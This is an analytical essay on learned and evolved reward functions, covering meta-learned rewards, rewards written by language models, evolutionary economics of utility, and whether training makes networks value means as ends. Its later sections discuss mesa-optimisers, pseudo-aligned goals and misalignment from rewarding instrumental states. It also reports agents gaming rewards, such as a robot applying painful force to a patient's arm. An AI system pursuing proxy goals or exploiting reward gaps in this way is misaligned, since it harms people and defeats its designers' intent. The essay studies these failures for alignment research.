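*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct successor to the early experiments. Each lifetime begins with a new task and a random policy, and only the reward function carries over to the next. The agent learns from this reward alone. The outer search adjusts the reward to increase the discounted total of the objective reward over the whole lifetime, averaged over tasks and starting policies. This follows the original definition of an optimal reward, but the reward function is a neural network instead of a short list of numbers.

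The network takes the agent's whole history as input, including objective rewards from earlier episodes, so it can favour places the agent has never visited or objects that have proved valuable. The agent's policy has no such memory and changes only as the agent learns.

Differentiating through a lifetime of thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues differentiated through five updates at a time and trained a second network to estimate the score for the rest of the lifetime. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. They then tested the resulting reward on new agents in four worlds.

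| World | What stays the same | What changes | What the learned reward led agents to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | There is one hidden goal | Its location, between lifetimes | Explore until they found the goal, then return to it |
| Random ABC | Object B is never good | The values of A, B and C, between lifetimes | Try A and C, then keep choosing the better one |
| Key-Box | Opening a box requires a key | The boxes' values, between lifetimes, and all positions, between episodes | Fetch the key and open good boxes |
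| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Which of the two is good, within a lifetime | Choose the good object, but commit less to it just before a swap |

In Empty Rooms, agents with the learned reward did better than agents with the objective reward or a bonus for rarely visited places. There is only ever one goal, so searching is useless once an agent has found it. The learned reward stopped rewarding exploration at that point, but two standard curiosity bonuses kept drawing agents away from the goal.

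In Random ABC, each episode ends when the agent reaches an object. The objects' values are drawn uniformly, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always chooses C earns an average of 0.25 per episode. One that tries A and C once each and then always chooses the better one earns about 0.40 per episode after those two trials. Over a lifetime of 50 episodes, ignoring discounting, the second agent earns about 19 points on average and the first earns 12.5. But the second agent has to try A once, which yields zero on average and loses points half the time.

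The learned reward encourages that visit. In one example, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The reward led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second and back to A in the third, and it penalised B throughout. When Zheng and colleagues trained the reward to raise the score of single episodes instead of whole lifetimes, it did worse in this world, because a disappointing visit to A then only lowered the score.

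Key-Box is the world most like Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open a box, but picking up the key earns no objective reward. The world has more than three billion states. Agents with the objective reward did not learn to open any box in 5,000 episodes, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captures the need for the key. They plot the learned rewards for the other three worlds but not for Key-Box, so we don't know how much reward, if any, the agent gets for picking up the key. It probably gets some, because a reward that came only from opening boxes would leave the agent with the same problem as the objective reward.

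In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turns negative a few episodes before each swap, while the agent is still choosing the object that scores 1. The agent's choices become more random, and it adapts faster when the values change. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for some lifetimes also penalised something the designer valued, but in Non-stationary ABC the penalty appears only when it is useful.

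These reward functions give the agent reward for means that recur across tasks, such as the key, but they can also stop rewarding a means once it has served its purpose. The best reward function in Hungry-Thirsty could not do this because it depended only on the agent's current state.

### Memory in the reward

The learned reward makes up for the agent's inability to remember what it found in earlier episodes. When Zheng and colleagues restricted the reward network to the current step, agents did much worse. They also tested RL², a method that uses the objective reward to train an agent with its own memory over many lifetimes. RL² did better than the agents with the learned reward, although those agents eventually reached a similar level. If a learned reward makes up for missing memory, an agent with memory should do at least as well without that reward, as RL² did.

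The comparison isn't a pure test of memory, though, because an RL² agent also starts each lifetime knowing how to move around. By contrast, the agents with the objective reward or curiosity bonuses carried nothing over from earlier lifetimes, so part of the learned reward's lead over them must come from what it contains about the family of tasks. The learned reward also outperformed MAML, a method that trains a starting policy, which can hold such knowledge too. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that a reward is the best place to store knowledge in general.

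### New actions and new learning algorithms

A reward that says where to go should still be useful to an agent that moves differently. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC by giving the learned reward to three new kinds of agent:

- agents whose controls were reversed, so that left meant right and up meant down
- agents with four extra actions for moving diagonally
- agents that used Q-learning, although the reward came from training with a different algorithm

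The reward helped all three kinds of agent. The policies from RL² and MAML did badly with reversed controls and couldn't be applied to the other two kinds.

The reward carried over because it depended on the states an agent reached, not on the actions it took. The bonuses in the earlier Atari experiments would probably fail the first test, because a bonus for pressing left would then reward moving right.

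Booth and colleagues found that many hand-written rewards worked with one algorithm but failed with others. In Random ABC, the reward carried over to new agents, but the test was narrow. The room and the objects stayed the same, and the new agents, like the old ones, had no memory of earlier episodes. Testing the reward on an agent that could remember which objects it had visited would show whether it still helps without that limit.

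### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (2023) began the work on rewards written by language models. In this system, the model writes several rewards as programs. The system trains an agent with each one, scores the agents with a fitness function and keeps the best reward. It then gives the model a summary of the results and asks for new proposals. The designer has to supply the fitness function, which is the designer's objective. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, since Eureka has no measure of good performance of its own.

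Some later systems don't select rewards by the designer's objective. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares 12 methods that revise rewards after training agents. Eight rank rewards by the task's score, one shows the score to the language model without using it for ranking, and three rely on judgments by people or other models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka in which GPT-6 Astra sees the results and compares the candidates itself, instead of applying a fixed rule. Selecting rewards by judgment can work well. In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, a method that relied on a model's ratings of recorded behaviour came second of eight, behind a version of the same method that ranked rewards by a numerical score.

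The winning programs usually reward intermediate steps. In one run of Eureka, the language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The rewards had separate parts for reaching the button, pressing it and centring the arm. After a million steps of training, the best reward led to success 89% of the time and the worst never did. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation, and its language model starts from a template with a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal.

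In these systems, the language model includes rewards for intermediate steps in its first proposals, and later rounds mostly adjust their weights. If the winning reward function rewards reaching the button, this shows that rewarding that step can work, but not that the search selected it over leaving the step unrewarded. The Hungry-Thirsty search tested this better because it included rewards that ignored thirst.

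*A Bird's-Eye View* also gives some support to the claim that the agent's limits matter. It used a modest learning algorithm for the robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solved several of them "under almost any reasonable reward". Similarly, the choice of reward mattered less for a better planner in the corridor. However, the stronger algorithm's success was a reason for the experiment's design, not a measured result. Most reasonable rewards for these tasks also reward intermediate steps, so a strong learner might still need some of those intermediate rewards.

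The winning rewards were more than reshaped copies of the ones people had written. The researchers measured the distance between rewards in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, so a distance of 0 means two rewards have the same best policies. On the robot-arm tasks, random rewards were about 0.65 from the benchmark's hand-written reward, while the winners were 0.2 to 0.3 away. Five rounds of search did not bring the winners closer, and closer rewards did not lead to better scores. But the hand-written reward also gives credit for reaching and grasping, so these distances don't measure how far the winners were from the objective of completing the task.

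A thorough search also exploits whatever the designer left out. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

For language models learning to reason, the evidence mainly supports the first claim, that a different reward can help. Razin and colleagues found early gains from some less accurate reward models, but they compared existing models and did not search for the best one. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* did search, but better performance alone doesn't show whether it rewarded useful reasoning steps, such as checking a calculation. Testing this would require removing the rewards for those steps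 and training the agents again.

### Searching for a learning rule instead

A designer can also keep the objective reward and search for a better way to learn from it. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* searched for both what agents should predict and how they should learn from their predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), scaled up this approach. Its agents share a network that determines how each one updates its policy and predictions. An outer search adjusts this network to improve the agents' performance, so it also uses the designer's objective.

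One version of the rule, trained on 57 Atari games, also worked well in two collections of environments it had not encountered. The rule improved as the researchers added environments, variety and experience. Since all three increased, the effect of variety alone is unclear.

With this learning rule, agents make extra predictions whose meaning the designers leave open, but they get no reward for intermediate states. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions indicated large future rewards. Such a prediction can give an agent an early signal about a distant reward, much as the thirst penalty did in Hungry-Thirsty. But it is closer to learned value than to primary reward, because the agent revises it with experience.

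Improving the learning rule is another way to work around an agent's limits. If a better rule can connect early steps with distant rewards, the designer has less need to reward those steps directly. Oh and colleagues compared their rule with other learning algorithms but not with learned rewards, so their results don't show whether searching for learning rules or searching for rewards makes better use of the same computing time.

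## Does natural selection show the same pattern?

People enjoy food, sex and play for their own sake, although natural selection favours a trait only if it leads to more surviving descendants. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people don't want only descendants and treat everything else as a means to having them. Their problem has the same form as the optimal reward problem. The number of surviving descendants is the objective, natural selection is the outer search, and *utility*, the economists' measure of how much someone wants something, corresponds to reward.

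Their answer has the same form. If people understood perfectly how their actions affect their descendants, those who wanted only descendants would leave the most. Without that understanding, people leave more descendants if they also want, for their own sake, some of the things that lead to having descendants.

### One decision about food

In the model, an agent makes a single decision, such as whether to eat. If it eats, it survives long enough to reproduce with probability p. If it doesn't, it survives with probability q. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. The agent gets a rough signal of each and turns the signals into estimates, but it has to use the same rule for every signal, however reliable the signal is. Survival is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth y. It therefore eats when

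y + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q).

An agent with y = 0 cares only about survival. Write Δ for the true advantage of eating, p − q, and δ for the agent's estimate of it. The agent is undecided when δ = −y. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that Δ tends to be larger when δ is larger, and prove that the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The value y = 0 is best only if eating and not eating are equally good on average in the cases where the agent judges them equal. If eating were better in those cases, an agent with a slightly larger y would eat more often and survive more often.

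In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance of survival without eating is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value, so it overestimates its chances without food and skips too many meals. The best y is 1/3. Working out the survival rates gives:

| Agent | Chance of survival |
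|---|---|
| Values only survival | 50.0% |
| Also values eating, with y = 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Values only survival and knows that q is always 1/3 | 55.6% |

A taste for eating closes almost half the gap between the misinformed and well-informed agents. The well-informed agent would gain nothing from that taste, just as an unlimited planner gains nothing from a new reward.

Selection could improve the agent's estimates instead, but the agent has only one rule for many situations. If q differs between situations, any rule makes y = 0 best for only one value of q. Samuelson and Swinkels also argue that tastes evolve more easily than knowledge. A small mutation can make someone like carrots a little more, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take a great many mutations. People also can't discover which nutrients lead to healthy births by trial and error within one lifetime.

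### Which means acquire utility

A means can be essential without having any utility of its own. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship. Giving a means utility corrects errors the agent would otherwise make, so the amount depends on those errors and not on how important the means is.

The correction can even be negative. In another example, the agent's estimates are right on average for both choices, and each choice succeeds a quarter of the time. But when the agent is undecided, the option it is considering succeeds only about 18% of the time, so selection favours agents that dislike that option. The theorem therefore implies that badly informed agents will nearly always attach some utility to their acts, but not that they will value any particular means.

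The same act may also need different corrections in different circumstances. A hunter often has good information about the dangers of a hunt, while someone looking at a cooked steak may know little about whether a famine is coming. In one of the paper's examples, the best correction in favour of eating is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak. A single taste for meat can't provide both corrections, but a taste of 1/8 can if it is combined with a displeasure of 1/4 at leaving a visible steak uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels offer this as an explanation of temptation, since a person who resists the steak would have been happier if they had never seen it.

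They use similar reasoning to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose snakebites always kill, and each crossing of an infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bite, with no sign of a snake otherwise. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but survivors learn to stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning and has a 63% chance of dying over 1,000 crossings. A learned fear would fade with each safe crossing, but an inborn fear unaffected by experience keeps the person out, much as a primary reward persists when the learned value of a state has gone.

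The agent in this model has limited information but all the time it needs to calculate. It makes one choice and learns nothing afterwards. Most of the machine experiments limited computation or learning time instead, although the foragers with mistaken models come close to this case. The model therefore supports the general claim that an agent's limits can make a different goal worthwhile. It doesn't explain why a reward for drinking helps in Hungry-Thirsty, where the difficulty is learning a long chain of actions.

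### Too few offspring to learn from

Other economists, Robson and Robalino (2025), point out a limit closer to a short lifetime in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, which is that people have too few children to learn from the results. Suppose choice A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while choice B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. A person with no inborn preference tries each once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tie. That person ends up with B, the worse choice, one time in three.

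After the trial, such people average 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, while people born preferring A average 5/3, or about 1.67. At these rates, the lineage born preferring A would be about eight times as large as the other after 30 generations. The inborn preference in effect gives each person the benefit of many ancestors' experience.

Individuals still have to learn whatever changes too quickly for selection to act on. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson showed that a suitable utility function lets individuals adapt rapidly to gambles whose probabilities they don't know in advance. In Robson and Robalino's version, people inherit their tastes in food and learn where to find each food. Singh and colleagues proposed the same division between primary reward and learned value.

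*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) works out what utility function would combine the two kinds of knowledge. For example, people aren't born knowing that their children benefit when their mate's immune system is compatible with their own, but compatible mates appear to smell good to them. Under certain conditions, the best utility function is the number of offspring plus a term for the acts themselves. A person with this utility function would give up some expected offspring for more food. Rayo and Robson point out that birth rates fell as incomes rose in modern times, which they take as evidence that people do value such things for their own sake.

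### Habituation and comparison

People get used to good fortune and judge what they have against what they hoped for. In 2007, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an evolutionary explanation based on two limits. People can feel only a certain range of happiness, and they can't notice small differences within it. If that range had to cover everything from 0 to 10,000 units of food, 90 units would feel the same as 100. A scale that moves with circumstances lets people tell the two apart. This explains why utility is relative, but not why people value the means at all.

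Someone who foresaw this adjustment might not think the extra food was worth the effort. Robson and Samuelson (2011) suggest in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that this may be why people overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use the definition of an optimal reward to test whether habituation and comparison help an agent learn. Their agents are Q-learners whose reward is

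w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the objective reward. The second term represents habituation, because it shrinks as the agent comes to expect what it gets. The third compares r with an aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets. The experimenters tried 1,330 combinations of weights in 100 versions of each world, along with various aspiration levels, learning rates and exploration rates. Food gave an objective reward of 1 and poison −1. The table shows the average total for the best agent of each kind.

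| World | Objective reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7 grid, agent restarts at a random place after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7 grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13 grid, agent restarts at a random place after eating | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

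Comparison helps because every place without food disappoints the agent, so untried places look better. Habituation helps when the food moves. In a simple world with four squares, the agent's estimate for staying at the food settles at 100 with the objective reward, 5 with comparison, and 1.04 with both comparison and habituation. Suppose the food then disappears, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent has an untried exit with an estimate of 0. With the objective reward, the estimate for staying never falls below 0, so the agent leaves only if it takes a random action. The estimate falls below 0 after about 52 steps with comparison and about 7 with both.

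These gains don't necessarily require a new goal. A fixed aspiration level subtracts the same amount from every reward, so an agent with comparison alone still has an objective reward, with a different constant. Dubey and colleagues report that the effect can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. But over one unbroken lifetime, by the same algebra as in Boxes, subtracting 0.9 from every reward gives exactly the same behaviour as starting every estimate at 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90.

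The effect of habituation can also be reproduced without a separate term in the reward. Subtracting w₂Q(s, a) from the reward gives the same updates as dividing the rest of the reward by 1 + w₂, lowering the discount factor from γ to γ/(1 + w₂) and raising the learning rate from α to α(1 + w₂). With w₂ = 0.1, the weight that did best when the food moved, the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.9. Dubey and colleagues kept γ fixed and left the interaction between γ and expectations for future work. A search that also varied γ might have found the same gains without a habituation term.

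The simulations also show how far an agent's own reward can diverge from its score. When agents chose among ten options whose payoffs kept changing, those whose aspiration level rose throughout life scored an average of 34,609, compared with 32,220 for those using the objective reward, even though their own reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues liken this to people who become more successful but less satisfied, although they acknowledge that treating reward as happiness is a simplification. When all the options were about equally good, comparison lowered the agent's reward without improving its choices.

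### Curiosity that owes nothing to food

These models assume that some means to an end are primary rewards, but an animal could instead learn to value them because they have led to food. Curiosity is a good test because experimenters can offer an animal the chance to explore without ever feeding it for doing so.

Singh and colleagues note that curiosity appears soon after birth and that it persists without food. These two pieces of evidence rule out different versions of the claim that curiosity is learned. If the only evidence were that curiosity appears early, older animals could still be exploring because of what they have since learned.

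Persistence alone would be weaker evidence, because animals that were fed only occasionally for an action can take a long time to stop doing it. That explanation doesn't work for an infant that has barely begun to learn. Together, the findings make it unlikely that curiosity is only learned value.

The experiments don't show why curiosity evolved, but the step condition of Boxes illustrates one possible reason. Agents that opened empty boxes in the first half of life were better prepared when food appeared in the second. Curiosity might have helped animals' ancestors in the same way, or it might have come with a larger brain that evolved for other reasons.

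### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In the earlier searches, a program scored the agents and chose which rewards to keep. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) removed this central selection. Its agents live together in a simulated world, where they gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and as time passes. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but has to learn its behaviour from scratch.

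The reward function has two inherited weights, one for each item of food eaten and one for the force the agent uses to move. Both start close to zero. The experimenters ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. Almost all the food rewards ended up positive, and most were above 4. When the weights changed through mutation alone, they spread in all directions, which suggests that selection made the food rewards positive.

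Kanagawa and Doya expected the reward for movement to be negative, since moving uses energy. Its weight was slightly negative in three runs but became large and positive in the other two. They suggest that rewarding movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, though it may make experienced agents waste energy.

A small positive weight on movement is enough to make it the main source of reward. By the paper's figures, an agent that moves at a moderate rate needs a meal about every 500 steps. If movement has a weight of 1 and food a weight of 4, the agent would collect about 250 in reward for moving between meals and only 4 for each meal. A means to an end, such as movement, can therefore provide nearly all of an agent's reward and still persist under selection.

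The evolved rewards also depended on the environment. When food was easy to find, the rewards hardly evolved. When the food supply moved around the corners of the world, the movement reward was mostly negative in all five runs. In worlds that also contained poison, which drains energy, most runs ended with a *positive* reward for eating the poison, though a smaller one than for normal food.

These results show that rewards for food can evolve without anyone scoring the agents. But the reward function could not depend on having children, so the results don't show that such rewards are better than rewarding reproduction itself. The earlier searches did include the objective reward among the candidates.

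### Evolution without a designer

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, stress that evolution has no aim, whereas the word "optimal" implies a search with one. Organisms have to survive long enough to reproduce, and very different organisms do so. They also change their surroundings, and so change which traits will succeed later. On this view, selection by survival is not the same as optimising an objective, although Hamidi and Deacon still trace animals' reward functions to evolution.

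Hamidi and Deacon also discuss theories in which something like natural selection acts on patterns of activity in the brain. If reward functions could evolve in this way, some of them might change within a lifetime, and the line between primary reward and learned value would be less clear. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

The best reply is that the economic models don't need a designer. Rayo and Robson call theirs a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, and Samuelson and Swinkels describe how that process could work. If undecided agents would do better on average by eating, those that like food slightly more will leave more descendants. Small changes like this can accumulate until further changes no longer help. In Robson and Robalino's example, the lineage with the better preference outgrows the other without anything in nature having to compare them.

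The reply works best when an agent's success doesn't depend on what other agents want, as Samuelson and Swinkels assume. But success often does depend on what others want. If most animals prefer the nearest food, one that prefers distant food may do better, but only until that taste becomes common. Reward functions then have no fixed score by which to rank them, and the guarantee that the optimal reward does at least as well as the objective reward has no clear meaning. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) argues more broadly that Robson's evolutionary scenarios neglect relevant ideas from other work on evolution.

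Even with a fixed score, selection may not reach the best reward. The agents that liked poison survived because they liked normal food more. So if an animal values something for itself, that isn't enough to show that valuing it helped the animal's ancestors.

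## Do these results imply that training turns means into ends?

Searches over rewards often favoured agents that value a means for itself, and natural selection may have done the same with animals. Training adjusts a neural network to raise its score on some objective, so perhaps it also leads the network to value means for themselves. In full, the argument is:

1. Selecting bounded agents by how well they perform favours those that value recurring means directly.
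2. Training a neural network selects it by how well it performs.
3. The network is bounded, and it comes to contain something that works as its own goal.
4. Some means recur across the network's training tasks.
5. So the network will tend to value those means for themselves.

Training may turn means into ends in some cases, but the reward experiments don't show that it generally does. They compared agents with different rewards, whereas most training keeps one reward and changes the agent's behaviour. The experiments are most relevant to networks that learn afresh in each of many short lifetimes, but even those networks can store information about useful means somewhere other than in a goal.

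### What it is to value a means for itself

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* defines terminal value as value that one can usually judge from a single event, whatever happens later. Instrumental value depends on what the event leads to, so adding up instrumental values can count the same good twice. For the parcel robot with γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9, the doorway 1 and the delivery 1. Their total of 2.9 is meaningless because it counts the same delivery three times.

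Reinforcement learning makes the same distinction, because an agent adds up rewards over time but uses the value of a state only to choose its actions.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes another difference between means and ends. Someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they have to go out for cocoa powder first, they don't want the oven to melt or the eggs to break in the meantime, because they still need both for the cake. Buying cocoa therefore comes with implicit constraints against spoiling the other steps, and those constraints disappear if buying cocoa becomes an end. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty had no such constraints, so only its small size kept agents from staying at the water.

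### When selection favours valuing the means

In the corridor, a doorway reward helped only planners that looked between three and five steps ahead. Samuelson and Swinkels found cases where selection favours disliking a means. So the first premise holds only for some limits and in some environments.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which valuing a means even slightly leads to the worst possible behaviour. The agent moves between three states. In the common state its reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

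With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Marklund and colleagues then mix some value into the reward:

new reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal's value is about 979 and the terminal goal's about 990. With β = 0.02, the new rewards are 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the instrumental goal and 999.8 for the terminal goal. Going round now earns about 10 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.6, so an agent that maximises the new reward stays there. Its true score is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, any β above about 0.011 gives the same result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the same thing happens when M is large enough and ε small enough.

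They trace the failure to two features of the environment. The agent cannot often return to the high-reward state, and it can keep returning to a state that has a high value but earns less than average. Hungry-Thirsty has the second feature but largely lacks the first, because an agent at the food can eat on every step until thirst returns, so a small thirst penalty could still work. Where both features are strong, selection by outcome would remove agents that valued the means for its own sake, unless they valued it very little.

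### Choosing a reward and learning from one

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the agent's value estimates or its policy, not its reward. How closely this resembles a search over rewards depends on the algorithm.

Q-learning is the training method least like the paper's search over reward functions. It corrects the agent's predictions without comparing one goal with another, and a means that stops leading to reward loses its value.

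Policy-gradient methods come closer to selection because they make an action more likely when a high return follows it. Sorg showed that for an agent that looks only one step ahead, searching for a reward with PGRD is the same as adjusting the policy directly. But a "reward" for going forward is then just a tendency to go forward, and calling it a goal explains nothing more. The two searches differ when the agent looks further ahead, because a reward in one state can then change its choices in many others. Policy-gradient training could therefore act as a search over goals if the network contained a planner and a goal for that planner, because training adjusts the network's weights and could change the goal by doing so.

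Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing AI training with evolution at all. By his estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a generation, at two per second for 20 years. Evolution changes the genome only once in that time, and in most species everything an animal learned is lost when it dies. AI developers use most of their computing power to train a single large model. Pope is mainly rebutting the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but he also concludes that people's indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence that AI systems will have the wrong values.

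In the Hungry-Thirsty search, the thirst penalty was useful because every new agent had to learn from scratch that water leads to food. Pope says AI training lacks this structure. A model that keeps what it has learned has to learn the link between water and food only once.

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character called Doomimir accepts that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, but denies that the differences affect the lesson. He points out that evolution is our only example of an outer search producing a general intelligence. This is some reason to worry that a trained network will have goals of its own. It is a weaker reason to expect those goals to be things that were repeatedly useful as means, because the case for valuing means depends on the agent having particular limits. One of the best-documented of these is a short life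 that begins in ignorance.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes another difference, called an information funnel. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly and so has to describe it compactly. Gradient descent sets each weight directly. The Hungry-Thirsty search had a very narrow funnel. Apart from learning settings, it could pass on only four reward numbers, so any information it gained about water had to go into the reward. A network with billions of weights has many other places to store the same information.

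### The closest case

In *meta-learning*, developers train a network on many tasks so that it learns quickly in each new one. A network trained with RL², for example, keeps its weights fixed during each lifetime and stores what it learns in a memory that starts blank. The weights, which capture what all the tasks share, can act like primary reward, and the memory like learned value.

Training here compares whole lifetimes by their outcome. But the weights might store a useful means as a habit, a fact about the world or a better way of searching, without making it a goal. RL² agents, for instance, did well in Random ABC with only the objective reward.

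Pope doubts that developers will give inner learning anything like the resources it has in evolution. He cites the meta-learning method MAML, whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing as its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner learning. However, large language models also learn on two levels. Training sets their weights, which usually stay fixed during a task, and they learn the task's details from the text in their context. The more a model has to learn from its context during each task, the more its situation resembles that of the agents in the reward experiments.

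### When the reward already pays for the means

Ordinary training can also produce agents that treat means as ends, because the reward function they are trained on already rewards means as ends. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short recorded episodes. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it but want to stay healthy. If she chose them for her health, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will serve her more of them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

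The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two episodes. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider the state in which each episode ends. If every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, people tend to choose the move that leads to the more valuable state, and the method takes this as evidence of a higher reward there. With unlimited data of this kind and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with M = 1,000, an agent that maximised this reward would stay at the instrumental goal. With longer episodes, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

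An agent does not have to be limited to make this mistake. One that was better at maximising the learned reward would make it more reliably.

### Does the network have a goal?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, so it is not an optimiser. They call a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it is itself an optimiser. The objective it searches with is its *mesa-objective*, and the objective that training uses to improve the network is the *base objective*. Developers control the base objective but, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, can't directly specify the mesa-objective.

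In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, a goal of reaching doors and a goal of reaching red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent with the second goal goes to the wrong place. They call a network with such a goal *pseudo-aligned*. Being red doesn't help the agent reach a door, so a goal that works in training need not be a means. Whatever makes a network pursue the wrong thing could just as easily make it pursue something that merely coincided with reward as something that helped earn it.

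Training is more likely to produce a mesa-optimiser when the tasks vary. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can do a total amount P of optimising. Producing a network that can do an amount x of its own searching uses up f(x) of this. Training spreads the rest over the N tasks, while the network applies all of x to whichever task it faces. The total for each task is

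(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, if P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100.

| Kinds of task | Training's contribution to each task | Network's own search | Share from the network's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999.75 | 0.5 | Almost none |
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable assumptions. In the model, every task is also completely different from the others, but the argument about means requires the tasks to have something in common.

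A network's limits can make search more or less likely. A small network may have to search because a general method of solving mazes takes up less space than the solutions to many mazes. But if the network has little time for each action, training will tend to store good responses in it as habits. A robot with a habit of walking to the doorway may have no goal of being there, and might not look for a detour if someone blocked the corridor. So the argument about means applies only to a network that searches enough to have a goal, but not well enough to work out the means whenever it needs them.

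Part of the dispute over trained networks, described in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, is whether they pursue reward itself. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this happens only under conditions too narrow to apply to future systems trained by reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that a broad range of algorithms do make reward the target.

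The answer depends partly on how the agent uses its reward. The foraging agents consulted their reward function whenever they planned, so that function was their goal by design. A policy-gradient algorithm uses reward only to determine how to change the network, and developers can delete the reward function after training without affecting what the network does. The reward experiments therefore don't directly show what such a network pursues. If Turner is right that it generally won't pursue reward, it could pursue a means to reward, but it could also pursue the task itself or something like redness.

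### Means that recur, and means that sometimes fail

Training tasks have some means in common. An agent that writes software, for example, nearly always has to read existing code first. But few means help every time, and an agent that values one for its own sake will pursue it even when it doesn't help.

Suppose pursuing a means gains an agent one point in 90% of tasks and loses it one point in the rest. An agent that always pursues the means averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. An agent that first checks whether the means will help averages 0.9 minus the points it loses by checking, so it does better if it loses less than 0.1. If the means helps in every task, checking gains nothing. Selection therefore favours an unconditional taste most strongly for means that almost never fail in training, or whose failures the agent can't predict.

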